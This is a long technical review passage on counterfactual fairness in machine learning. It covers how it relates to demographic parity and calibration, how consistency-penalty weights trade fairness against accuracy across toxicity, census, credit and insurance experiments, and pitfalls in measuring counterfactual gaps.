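The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity works only if people's background causes, U, are independent of the sensitive attribute. A counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution whichever group the edit assigns a person to, so a group's predictions depend only on its members' backgrounds. If backgrounds have the same distribution in every group, so do predictions. Kusner and colleagues had already described their definition as a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity" in such cases. Hair length violates the independence condition because it differs between the sexes and the edit holds it fixed.

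Where the condition holds, unequal rates are enough to refute counterfactual fairness, and no counterfactual copy is needed. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for graduate admissions when the variables share no hidden cause. But counterfactual fairness then has the same weakness as parity. Men and women applied to different departments, so the overall rates would differ even if every department treated them alike.

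Only the proof of the converse is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its prediction to be the background variable. They then define a new predictor that returns this variable. Parity makes the variable independent of the group, and changing the group does not change the variable's value, so the new predictor passes the counterfactual test.

Silva replies that this variable is only a calculation labelled as causal, because a real background variable has to determine what the person's features would have been in the other group. Silva's counterexample works with any feature that follows a bell curve in each group, such as an exam score. Suppose scores average 500 in one group and 600 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100 in both. A predictor rates everyone by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average,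 so both groups have the same distribution of ratings and parity holds.

A woman in the lower-scoring group has 600 points and a rating of 1. Her rating in the other group depends on ρ, here the correlation between the scores that the same person would get in the two worlds:

- If ρ is 1, her copy scores 700 and also gets a rating of 1.
- If ρ is 0, her copy could be anyone in the other group, with an average rating of 0.
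- If ρ is −1, her copy scores 500 and gets a rating of −1.

All three fit the same data, and no experiment can distinguish them, because nobody takes the exam in both worlds. Silva accepts that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under an equation that forces ρ to be 1, but points out that this result then depends on the equation, not on parity alone.

The two sides differ mainly over who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter start with a predictor and build a causal model to suit it, and they acknowledge that parity may not be enough when someone else has specified the causal model. Silva takes the causal model as given, which is also the position of a bank that has to defend its edit to a regulator.

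If the bank can choose the model freely, it can pass the consistency test by changing how the six loan applicants are paired. Suppose it approves the two older applicants with the longest tenure, numbers 4 and 5, and the two younger applicants with the shortest, numbers 2 and 3. Parity holds because the bank approves two-thirds of each group. An edit that keeps applicants' tenure ranks pairs applicant 1, whom the bank declined, with applicant 4, whom it approved. An edit that reverses the ranks pairs 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, and both applicants in every pair get the same decision. The bank therefore passes if it is allowed to assume that the young people with the longest tenure would have had the shortest had they been older. De Lara and colleagues, whose maps between groups allow the same thing, call this risk "fair-washing".

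Parity alone is a poor guide to how many decisions would flip if the attribute changed. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) take an example with one yes-or-no outcome and work out every causal model that fits the same data. If a bank approves half of each group, their formula allows any flip rate from 0 to 100%. If it approves 90% of each group, the flip rate cannot exceed 20%, but only because the bank declines so few people. They also prove that if the attribute influences every feature and all features are discrete, only a constant prediction is counterfactually fair in almost all causal models.

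Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment supports Silva on this point. Using data about law students, they compared a method that infers each student's hidden "knowledge" with two simple methods that adjust predictions to satisfy parity. All three passed a statistical test for parity, but the knowledge-based method ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the other two. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude the definitions are basically equivalent "when considered across an entire population", but counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals.

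### Edits that do guarantee parity

De Lara and colleagues prove that full agreement within pairs, which a consistency penalty encourages, implies demographic parity if the edited copies of each group have the same distribution as the real members of the other group. For example, younger applicants get the same predictions as their copies, and the copies as a group have the same distribution as the older applicants, so both age groups get the same distribution of predictions. This holds even if the causal model behind the edit is wrong about every individual.

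This explains the two results in the proxy example. When the edit flipped only a, 90% of the copies kept the proxy value typical of their old group, so they did not resemble the other group. The copies did resemble the other group when the edit also flipped r.

A weaker guarantee holds when pairs agree only partially. With a matching edit, the difference in average scores cannot exceed the average absolute difference within pairs, and the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the flip rate in either group. The bank can use these limits to check its edit. In the original table of six applicants, the flip rate among the younger ones was 33%, but the parity gap was 67 percentage points. The edit therefore cannot have made the younger group match the older one, and the groups must differ in some way that the edit does not change.

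The guarantee covers parity only. A group's approval rate is

$$\text{FPR}+\pi\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}),$$

where π is the share of its members who would repay and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. If their repayment rates differ, their approval rates can then match only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the decisions carry no information about repayment. With a matching edit and unequal repayment rates, full agreement therefore rules out equalised odds for any useful model.

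In De Lara and colleagues' experiments, the consistency penalty tended to improve parity, and it did better on agreement within pairs than an existing method that targets parity directly. That method reached the same level of parity with less loss of accuracy, so a developer who wants only parity has reason to prefer it.

### Which group measure matches which bias

Anthis and Veitch derive the matching group measure from how bias enters the data. In one of their three cases, the measure is calibration, which requires that the outcome be equally common in every group among people who receive the same prediction.

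Police bias can cause errors in the labels by affecting whose crimes get recorded but not who commits them. In that case, the features that race does not influence are unrelated to race. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only those features, so it satisfies demographic parity.

**Selection by outcome.** In the earlier example of data on people who had lab tests, socioeconomic status and the usable features are related only through illness. They are therefore independent among people with the same diagnosis, as equalised odds requires.

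**Selection by features.** A bank has records only for its own customers, and both finances and group membership affect who becomes a customer. Group membership is related to repayment only through the features the predictor uses, so the predictor is calibrated.

Anthis and Veitch also measured the group differences of the counterfactually fair predictor under each bias in their simulations on income data. The table omits the signs of these differences.

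| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the labels | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection by features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, only the predicted measure is close to zero. The researchers created the biases themselves, so this confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real datasets fit one of the three cases, and many will contain more than one bias.

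Anthis and Veitch state these links as equivalences, so in the right case a group measure could serve as a test of counterfactual fairness. This doesn't contradict Silva, because Anthis and Veitch also assume "faithfulness", which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. Silva's exam predictor relies on such a cancellation, because it subtracts each group's average to offset the group's effect on scores. Training a model to equalise a group measure encourages these cancellations, so the test is least reliable for models trained in this way.

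Jung and colleagues raise the same doubt about faithfulness. On the smile task, five methods designed for group fairness all narrowed the equalised odds gap, but their flip rates were between 15.8% and 18.7%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary training. The evidence is mixed, because on the hair-colour task the best of the five cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 4.6%.

### Parity among people with the same background

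Generali Lince and colleagues offer a more exact link for their school example, on the further assumption that ability is independent of gender. The edit keeps a girl's ability, changes her gender and draws the chance events that affect her coursework again, so her copy is a random boy of the same ability. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability V:

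$$P(\hat{Y}\le y \mid V=v, S=s)=P(\hat{Y}\le y \mid V=v, S=s')$$

for every threshold y, every ability v and all genders s and s′. Because ability has the same distribution in both groups, this implies parity overall, but overall parity does not imply it. It also asks for less than agreement within each pair, since a girl and her copy may get different predictions because of chance. A penalty on the difference between them would discourage that as well.

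Their simulation shows how overall parity can leave unfairness between people of equal ability. The feature that predicts the outcome rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. A method that enforces overall parity matches people by their rank on this feature, so it gives the ablest members of one group the same scores as the least able members of the other. The parity method left 25% of the original unfairness, while Generali Lince and colleagues' method removed practically all of it with an error about 18% higher.

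On the law school data, the stricter requirement of parity at each level of ability raised the prediction error only slightly more than overall parity did. With ability estimated from a causal model, overall parity raised the error by 5.2% and left 8.8% of the unfairness at fixed ability, while parity at each level of ability raised the error by 5.4% and left 0.9%.

The results changed when a neural network estimated ability instead. Enforcing overall parity made the unfairness at fixed ability 16.6 times as large. Enforcing parity at each ability level cut that unfairness to a fifth but left 77% of the overall difference between Black and white students. If the estimated ability had been independent of race, most of the overall difference should have disappeared too. The estimate probably still contained information about race, so students whom the method treated as equally able were not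 comparable in the way the definition requires.

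## What happens as the weight is increased

Raising λ brings the two predictions in a pair closer together, but the effect on performance varies widely between experiments. Researchers measure this effect with a sweep, in which they train the same model several times on the same data and change only λ. In some published sweeps, the counterfactual gap nearly vanishes while measured performance barely changes. In others, performance falls steadily as the gap closes, and in a few it rises and falls.

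Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Let L be the task loss and R the disagreement on the training data, and compare a model trained at a weight λ₁ with one trained at a larger weight λ₂. If training finds the lowest possible penalized loss each time, neither model can do better than the other at the other's own weight:

$$L_1+\lambda_1R_1\le L_2+\lambda_1R_2,\qquad L_2+\lambda_2R_2\le L_1+\lambda_2R_1.$$

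Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0, so a larger weight never increases the disagreement. The first inequality then implies that a larger weight never lowers the task loss. This holds only for those two quantities, and only on the training data. Accuracy, differences between groups and disagreement on other kinds of pairs can each rise or fall.

### Toxic comments: the gap nearly vanishes

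Garg and colleagues tested λ at 0.05, 1 and 5 on text, keeping every other setting fixed. They trained convolutional neural networks, which look for telling short phrases, on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. To measure fairness, they used comments from another internet forum, where people mention identity groups more often. They computed the counterfactual gap only on comments of at most ten words or word-like units, because a swapped word is more likely to make sense in a short text.

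The table gives the counterfactual gap on probabilities. Its last two columns show how much identity words differ, averaged over all pairs, in true negative rate (the share of non-toxic comments the classifier does not flag) and true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it flags).

| Training | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, held-out words (non-toxic) | Difference in true negative rate | Difference in true positive rate |
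|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |

A weight of 0.05 halves the gap on non-toxic comments, and a weight of 1 removes 95% of it. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 changes little, because almost none of the gap is left. The gap also shrinks on artificial non-toxic sentences built from templates, which the classifiers never trained on. There it falls from 0.180 without the penalty to 0.082, 0.015 and 0.004 at weights of 0.05, 1 and 5.

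The AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, barely changed, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But Garg and colleagues computed it on Wikipedia comments, where identity words are rarer than on the forum, so it mostly reflects comments that the penalty doesn't affect. If one comment in twenty mentioned a group, about 10% of the comparisons behind the AUC would involve such a comment. If the penalty then made the classifier get an extra 2% of those comparisons wrong, the AUC would fall by only 0.002. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when log-loss rises, even among the affected comments.

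### The toxic comments that the classifier missed

The drawback appears when the test covers only comments with identity words. At a threshold of 50%, the methods that reduced the gap classified more non-toxic comments correctly but caught fewer toxic ones. As λ rose to 5, true negative rates became more equal across identity words, but true positive rates became less equal, with the difference growing from 0.082 to 0.112.

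The smallest weight, λ = 0.05, avoided this. Both differences were slightly below those of the ordinary classifier, and the counterfactual gap was half as large. The drop in the true positive difference, from 0.082 to 0.078, is small enough to be due to chance, and the table gives only the average of ten runs, not their spread. Still, a moderator who cares about missed abuse has a reason to prefer λ = 0.05 to λ = 5 that neither the counterfactual gap nor the AUC shows.

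To find out what went wrong, Garg and colleagues compared the classifier trained at λ = 5 with the ordinary one on toxic comments that contain identity words. The penalized classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinary one had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One author then judged which of these comments belonged to an asymmetric pair, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", and found 27 among the 83 and none among the 20.

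Asymmetric pairs therefore explain about a third of the newly missed comments. A general drop in scores could plausibly explain the other 56. If the ordinary classifier treated many identity words as a sign of abuse, removing that association lowers the score of every comment that contains them. More harmless comments then fall below the threshold, but so do some abusive ones. Lowering the threshold might catch some of the missed comments, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

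Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments was meant to protect asymmetric pairs, but it did not. At λ = 1, this version cut the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and uses the same list wherever the word occurs. Training with the penalty on non-toxic comments made the lists for different identity words nearly interchangeable, and this carried over to toxic comments. The average cosine similarity between identity words, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. At λ = 5, it was 0.87 with the full penalty and 0.81 with the restricted one.

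### Identity words outside the list

At the largest weight, the gap on the 12 held-out words fell by only 16%, from 0.091 to 0.076, while the gap on the 35 words used in training fell by 99%. The held-out gap did not fall steadily as the weight increased, since it was 0.078 at λ = 0.05 and 0.084 at λ = 1. Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments gave a gap of 0.095, slightly worse than using no penalty. The penalty directly reduces score differences only between the words on its list, so training puts little pressure on the classifier to change how it treats other words.

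Blindness masks only listed words, so it did no better on held-out words, where the gap was 0.090. The toxicity scores of four sentences that begin "Some people are" and end with an identity word show the consequence.

| Training | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
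| λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness gives the three listed words the same score, but that score is above 0.5, so the classifier flags all three harmless sentences. It does not flag the sentence about Christians, because "Christian" was not on the list. At λ = 5 all four sentences score 0.14, so none is flagged. This result is better than the average for held-out words would suggest, so the example overstates how well the penalty works. It still shows that two models with the same near-zero gap can give very different scores, so a sweep should report error rates on the affected comments as well as the gap.

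### Incomes, reoffending and crime rates

On tabular data, accuracy more often falls steadily as the weight increases. De Lara and colleagues tried eleven weights from 0.0001 to 10 on four datasets, with ten random train-test splits of each. They used logistic regression to predict high incomes in the Adult census data and reoffending in the COMPAS data, and linear regression to predict law students' grades and the violent crime rates of US communities. The penalty was the squared difference between the predictions for people and for their optimal-transport counterparts. As λ grew, accuracy fell and the share of people treated consistently rose, with little variation between splits.

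Their measure of consistent treatment is more lenient for numerical predictions than for decisions. A decision counts as consistent if it matches the decisions for at least 90% of a person's weighted counterparts. A predicted grade or crime rate only has to be within half the average difference between two randomly chosen outcomes of the counterparts' predictions. If outcomes follow a bell curve, that tolerance is about 0.56 standard deviations, so a model could shift every prediction by half a standard deviation when race changes and still score 100%. The regression curves can therefore level off well before the gap has closed.

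Ma and colleagues also used the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a neural network as the predictor. Their edit changes marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer, most of which matter for income. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the gaps shrank and accuracy fell. They then raised λ as far as 1,000 and plotted the predicted values for men and women, which overlapped more as λ grew. Overlap is weak evidence of success at such large weights, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction also produces perfect overlap.

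To compare their method with others, Ma and colleagues combined the two goals into one score, accuracy − γ × (average squared difference in probabilities), with γ between 0.1 and 1. At γ = 1, a difference of 10 percentage points within every pair lowers the score as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. At γ = 0.1, the same difference lowers it as much as losing a tenth of a point. Such a score can rank models, but the ranking depends on γ, and somebody has to justify that choice, just as they would for λ.

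Grari and colleagues tested ten weights on the crime data, with five runs each, and again found that larger weights gave fairer predictions and larger errors. They also compared training with no penalty to training with one chosen weight on eight datasets. In the table, the gap is the average squared difference within pairs, measured on logits for the first four datasets and on predictions for the rest.

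| Data | Sensitive attribute | Performance: no penalty → penalty | Gap: no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank telemarketing | age | accuracy 90.64% → 90.60% | 0.038 → 0.000 |
| COMPAS | race | accuracy 67.12% → 66.73% | 0.0118 → 0.0001 |
| Adult | gender | accuracy 84.22% → 83.74% | 0.0114 → 0.0002 |
| Simulated insurance, yes/no outcome | age | accuracy 99.49% → 93.19% | 0.1426 → 0.0001 |
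| Motor insurance | driver's age | squared error 0.938 → 0.941 | 0.0285 → 0.0009 |
| US census areas | share of women | squared error 0.274 → 0.289 | 0.0615 → 0.0009 |
| Crime | share of an ethnic group | squared error 0.412 → 0.452 | 0.741 → 0.015 |
| Simulated insurance, cost | age | squared error 0.454 → 0.572 | 0.2490 → 0.0014 |

The penalty removed more than 96% of the measured gap in every row, but the loss in performance ranged from almost nothing to 6.3 points of accuracy or a 26% increase in squared error. The three real classification tasks each lost less than half a point of accuracy. Accuracy is the only performance measure for these tasks, and it can stay flat while log-loss rises. In the real regression tasks, squared error, which reflects every change in a prediction, rose by 0.3%, 5.5% and 9.7%. The datasets differ, so this does not establish that accuracy missed a loss in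 performance, but it is a reason to measure log-loss before concluding that the penalty did no harm in the classification tasks.

### Why one curve is flat and another steep

The earlier linear example suggests that the flat curves and the steadily falling ones have the same form at different scales. If the attribute's coefficient in the label is β instead of 0.5, a squared penalty still leaves the same share of the gap at a given λ, while the added squared error is

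$$\beta^2\left(\frac{4\lambda}{1+4\lambda}\right)^2.$$

At λ = 1, the penalty adds 0.0064 to the squared error if β is 0.1, 0.16 if β is 0.5 and 0.64 if β is 1. Plotted against λ on the same scale, the error would look flat for β = 0.1 and steep for β = 1. The increase depends on how much the edited feature helps predict the label beyond what the model can learn from other features.

The experiments fit this account where it can be checked. In Grari and colleagues' simulated insurance data, a formula makes the cost depend directly on age, and these data show the largest loss of accuracy in the table. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026) tests the opposite extreme with a small artificial dataset. Its sensitive feature is correlated with one of the two features that determine the outcome but has no effect of its own, so it adds no information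 once those two are known. When the sensitive feature was changed, an ordinary model's predictions differed by 0.0085 on average, and the paper's penalty reduced this difference to 0.0000. A perfect model would show no difference, so removing it need not reduce accuracy.

The toxicity results include both cases. In most comments, the group mentioned adds little information beyond the other words. In the asymmetric comments, the group mentioned is what makes the comment toxic, and the classifier trained at λ = 5 missed more of these. The overall AUC stays flat because it mostly reflects comments where changing the group does not matter.

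A flat curve can also mean that the model predicted poorly to begin with. On the motor insurance data, the squared error was 0.938 without a penalty. If the outcome was scaled to have a variance of 1, as is common, the model explained only about 6% of the variation. A penalty can't make such a model much less accurate, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a better model would lose.

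If the edit changes only the sensitive attribute, a fully consistent model cannot use that attribute, so it can do no better than the best model trained without it. Before testing different weights, a developer can therefore estimate how much full consistency would worsen predictions by training one model with the attribute and one without, then comparing their log-loss on validation data. If the two are nearly equal, log-loss should change little as the weight increases. If the edit also changes mediators, the second model should have access only to what the edit leaves unchanged, including the inferred background.

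### Irregular curves

Zhao and Ng swept λ on seven datasets, in tasks that included predicting incomes, salaries, medical charges and the time until a patient dies. Their penalty compares people with their neighbours instead of with edited copies, but λ plays the same role. They report the share of people whose prediction differs from their neighbours' average by more than a set tolerance. Larger weights generally lowered that share, but not at every step in every dataset. They therefore treat a sweep as a set of models to choose from and do not assume that the next larger weight will give a fairer model.

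The inequality at the start of this section explains how that can happen even if training works perfectly. The penalty uses the average squared difference, while the curve shows how many people exceed the tolerance. Suppose two people differ from their neighbours' averages by 0.10 and 0, and the tolerance is 0.005, so only the first person exceeds it. If a larger weight changes both differences to 0.01, the average squared difference falls from 0.005 to 0.0001, but now both people exceed the tolerance.

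Small datasets add noise. The results for predicting the time until an event varied most between datasets, particularly on two with 481 and 432 people. If a fifth of the 432 were set aside for testing, one person crossing the tolerance would change the reported share by more than a percentage point. Neural networks add more noise, because training rarely finds the exact minimum and two runs at the same weight can reach different solutions. Several runs are therefore needed to tell whether a dip or bump at one weight is a real effect.

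Zhao and Ng also checked their models with two measures that their penalty does not use. As the weight rose, direct differences between neighbours fell, and people's predicted classes matched those of their nearest neighbours more often. Average consistency, which measures this agreement, rose from 0.893 to 0.947 on the Adult data and from 0.880 to 0.990 on COMPAS. A classifier that gives everyone the same label would have a consistency of 1, so a value of 0.990 is hard to interpret without a performance figure. The individuals with inconsistent predictions often differed between the two measures, and on COMPAS the correlation between the measures was close to zero for many settings. An improvement in the average therefore does not show which individuals were treated more consistently.

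### Summing up a sweep in one number

Some researchers reduce the whole curve to a single number. Kher and colleagues, for example, use the area under a straight line fitted to each method's results, which is not the AUC of a classifier. They trained three to five models at each weight on simulated insurance data for 5,000 people and on the crime data, with 1,794 records for training and 200 for testing. In their plot, a larger area is better. Their own penalty, which compares whole distributions of predictions, had a larger area than the squared difference used by Grari and colleagues when both used the same generator of edited copies.

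A straight line is a poor summary if the true trade-off is curved. In the linear example with β = 0.5, closing half the gap adds 0.0625 to the squared error, but a line between the two ends would put the increase at 0.125, twice the true figure. A developer relying on the line might reject a moderate weight that adds little error. The area also grows with the range that a method's points cover, so a comparison is fair only if both methods' points cover the same range. Kher and colleagues also measured fairness with the quantity that their own penalty minimizes, which favours the model trained on it.

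Dong and Quan instead set the weight by a formula. Their model is a transformer, a network that computes how strongly each feature should draw on each of the others, and these strengths are called attention weights. In preliminary runs, they penalized differences in predictions directly. That made the predictions counterfactually fair but substantially reduced performance, which they attribute to the penalty constraining the whole network. They therefore penalize differences in the attention weights that link the sensitive feature to the others, and set

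$$\lambda = 10^{\lfloor L/R\rfloor},$$

where L is the task loss and R the penalty on the first batch of training records, and the brackets mean rounding down. Their architecture routes the sensitive feature through those attention weights, so that equal attention should lead to equal predictions.

The formula is very sensitive to the first batch. With a task loss of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.24, the ratio is 2.9 and λ is 100. If a different first batch gave a penalty of 0.23, the ratio would be 3.04 and λ would be 1,000. Dong and Quan find that the rule generally achieves counterfactual fairness in their experiments. But it can skip the moderate weights that, in the linear example, close most of the gap with only a small part of the final loss in accuracy. A developer could use the formula's weight as the starting point for a sweep, but would still need to train at smaller weights to see whether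 they were enough.

### Training and testing on the same copies

Most of the tabular sweeps use the same method to make edited copies for training and for testing. If both sets of copies contain the same error, the gap measured on the test copies can disappear while the true gap remains. The true gap can be measured in Grari and colleagues' simulated data, because the formulas that generated the data also give each person's true counterfactual copies.

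For predicted insurance costs, the penalty cut the gap on generated copies by more than 99%, from 0.2490 to 0.0014. It cut the gap on the true copies by 82%, from 1.1248 to 0.2013. The remaining gap on the true copies was more than 140 times the gap on the generated ones. Even without a penalty, the gap on the true copies was 4.5 times as large as on the generated ones.

The simulated data with a yes/no outcome also show that poor copies can make it look as if agreement sacrifices little accuracy. Grari and colleagues compared three generators, each of which infers a person's background and then recreates the features for another age. The generators differ in how strongly they are trained to keep information about age out of the inferred background. The first has no special training for this, the second matches the distribution of backgrounds across age groups, and the third trains a second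 network to predict age from the background and learns to make those predictions fail.

| Copies used in training | Accuracy | Gap on true copies (squared, on logits) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.5% | about 0.18 |
| Background distributions matched | 99.3% | 0.156 |
| No special effort | 95.9% | 0.133 |
| Second network guesses age | 93.2% | 0.001 |

Of the three penalties, the one that lowered accuracy least, by 0.2 points, removed about an eighth of the true gap. The one that removed nearly all of the gap lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Someone comparing accuracy alone would choose the generator that reduced the gap least. The true gap can't be measured on real data, so if accuracy barely changes as the weight increases, it could mean that the attribute does little to predict the label or that the counterfactual copies failed to change what the attribute influences.

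Ma and colleagues face this problem on the Adult data, where they measured the gap with generated copies. They tested their generator on artificial and partly artificial data, where the true copies are known. The average squared difference between the generated and true copies was 0.05 to 0.14, on a scale where the average squared difference between people's real mediators and their true copies is 1. This is good evidence that the generator works well on data of that kind, but it can't confirm that the Adult copies are equally close.

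A developer can at least test the model on copies made by a second method. De Lara and colleagues trained on optimal-transport copies of the law students, then measured the gap on both those copies and copies from a causal model. The two gaps stayed almost identical as λ rose, and the predictions still varied considerably. The agreement was expected because the causal model is linear, and the two methods should produce the same copies for linear models. If a nonlinear model describes the students better, both sets of copies could have the same error.

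## When the penalty does not change the model's behaviour

A flat curve can also mean that the penalty did not change the model. Wasif and colleagues tried five penalty weights on German credit data and report that accuracy, log-loss and the flip rate were practically the same at each, while the counterfactual gap rose slightly. Their paper gives enough detail to test several explanations, most of which could apply to other models.

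### A loan model split between three institutions

Wasif and colleagues study vertical federated learning, in which institutions that hold different facts about the same people train one model without pooling their records. In the credit experiment, a bank holds account histories and loan details, an employer holds job and housing data, and a credit bureau holds savings and collateral. Each institution runs its columns through a small neural network and sends only the output to a server, which combines the three outputs to predict default. A trusted party holds the applicants' age group, which is not an input to the model.

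Training has three main components:

1. The feature mask determines what the edit may change. The trusted party counts how many people in each age group fall into each range of a feature, then adds random noise to limit what the counts reveal about any one person. The server uses the noisy counts to score how strongly each feature depends on age, and the ranking described earlier sorts the features into fixed features, mediators and proxies.
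2. A generator at each institution makes the edited copies. It compresses a person's features into a few numbers, then rebuilds the mediators from those numbers and the other age group. Its own loss term favours mediators that are realistic for that group. The copy receives only 20–25% of the resulting change.
3. The server computes the consistency penalty on the logits of each pair.

On the credit data, the full method had a flip rate of 0.09% and an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 0.68% and 73.5% for the best of four alternatives. When the mix of ages differed between training and test data, the full method's flip rate was 0.12%, compared with 6.2%. The alternatives also edit features differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty. The sweep comes closer, as does an ablation that removes one component at a time.

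### Five weights, one accuracy

| λ | Accuracy | Log-loss | Counterfactual gap (logits) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.87% | 0.5781 | 0.0017 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 71.87% | 0.5780 | 0.0020 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 71.87% | 0.5780 | 0.0024 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 71.87% | 0.5780 | 0.0027 | 0% |
| 1.6 | 71.87% | 0.5780 | 0.0031 | 0% |

If the edits stay the same and training finds the minimum, a larger weight cannot increase disagreement on the training data. Here the gap nearly doubled, but it remained tiny, since a logit difference of 0.0031 changes a probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

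The penalty may have had almost nothing to remove, since the gap was already 0.0017 without it. The model hardly distinguishes between applicants. In this dataset, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so predicting a 70% chance of repayment for everyone would give 70% accuracy and a log-loss of 0.611. A model whose predictions are this close to constant can't treat the two members of a pair very differently.

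The choice of mask probably narrowed that room further. Wasif and colleagues also varied the share of features that the mask treats as influenced by age. The sweep's figures match those for a share of 33%, although the main experiments use 60%. Of the five shares they tried, 33% gave the smallest gap and was the only one with no flips.

The sweep may also include fewer runs than reported. Wasif and colleagues give the number as 30, but every accuracy and flip rate in their sweeps fits a multiple of 1/1,500, which is what five runs on 300 test applicants would produce. With only five runs, zero flips in 1,500 predictions would still be compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 0.2%.

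### Was the penalty switched on?

The penalty was off for the first 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and training stopped once the validation score had gone 35 epochs without improving. In the paper's runtime measurements, runs on the same data lasted an average of 40.1 epochs (standard deviation 4.7). If the sweep's runs were about as long, the penalty turned on shortly before the end in some of them and never in others. Many training programs also restore the model from its best epoch, which here would be around epoch 5, before the penalty started.

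That would explain why accuracy is identical to four digits at every weight, but it is inferred from the settings, and some evidence counts against it. The runtime measurements used batches of 256 people, while the settings for the main experiments specify the whole training set at once, so the sweep's runs may have stopped at different times. Wasif and colleagues also describe training curves in which the gap rises and then levels off after the penalty switches on, so the penalty was active in some runs. The gap varies with λ, so the weight had some effect, perhaps mostly on the generator, which trains on the same total loss as the classifier.

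### The ablation points the other way

| Version | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap (logits) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.9% | 0.0045 | 0.11% |
| No mask | 72.2% | 0.0094 | 0.36% |
| No generator | 70.9% | 0.0233 | 0.94% |
| No penalty | 71.7% | 0.0076 | 0.63% |

Removing the penalty raised the flip rate from 0.11% to 0.63%. With 300 test applicants, that is about two flips per run instead of one every three runs. Over 30 runs, it would be about 57 flips instead of 10, which is hard to attribute to chance. Wasif and colleagues conclude on their project page that all three components matter.

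However, the two tables give different results for the model without a penalty. Its gap is 0.0017 and its flip rate is 0% in the sweep, compared with 0.0076 and 0.63% in the ablation. At the ablation's rate, even five runs should have produced about nine flips. A wider mask in the ablation could account for part of the difference. The ablation's flip rate is also odd, because its reported standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points is possible only if nearly every run produced exactly two flips. The evidence that the penalty prevents one or two flips per 300 applicants therefore comes largely from one doubtful row.

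The generator's own loss term mattered more than λ. Raising its weight from zero to 0.005, the smallest positive value tested, cut the gap from 0.0294 to 0.0037 and the flip rate from 0.93% to 0%. Accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Without this term, nothing trains the generator to make realistic copies, so the larger gap at zero weight may come from unrealistic copies rather than from a classifier that relies more on age.

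The same doubt applies to comparisons between methods. In one of Wasif and colleagues' case studies, a method that edits every feature changed the applicant's mediators by 0.52, while their own method changed them by 0.25. A larger edit usually produces a larger gap, even with the same classifier.

### Fewer flips, same difference between groups

Wasif and colleagues also predicted incomes from 60,000 Californian census records, with race as the sensitive attribute. Compared with the baseline, their method cut the flip rate from 0.79% to 0.20% and raised accuracy from 79.5% to 79.9%. The demographic parity gap, here the largest difference between any two racial groups, fell only from 0.582 to 0.577. The gap's standard deviation across runs was about 0.17, so this change is indistinguishable from noise.

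With these copies, the penalty could do little more to improve parity. When copies match the real members of the other group, the parity gap cannot exceed either group's flip rate. Here the parity gap was 58 percentage points, but the baseline's flip rate was below 1%. Small groups may have had higher flip rates than this average, but the parity gap is so much larger that the edits almost certainly left most of the difference between groups in place.

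### Copies that barely differ

An edit can be too small to reveal how much a model relies on the sensitive attribute. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the sensitive feature, which in effect tests only tiny edits. Suppose age group is coded as 0 or 1, and the model's score is flat near both values but jumps somewhere between them. The slope is then zero for every real applicant, yet switching an applicant from 0 to 1 can change the decision.

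Dimanov and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with this penalty on four datasets, including German credit with age as the sensitive feature. The feature's apparent importance fell under six explanation methods, while accuracy changed little. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, so they were still using the feature. This concealment can arise unintentionally, because it satisfies the penalty while preserving accuracy.

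Wasif and colleagues make larger edits than that, but these cover only a fifth of the full change, so the penalty still does not test the rest. Their formula also minimizes the total loss over both the generator's and the classifier's settings. Unless the code prevents it, training can therefore reduce the penalty by changing the generator to make copies that the classifier does not respond to, while leaving the classifier unchanged.

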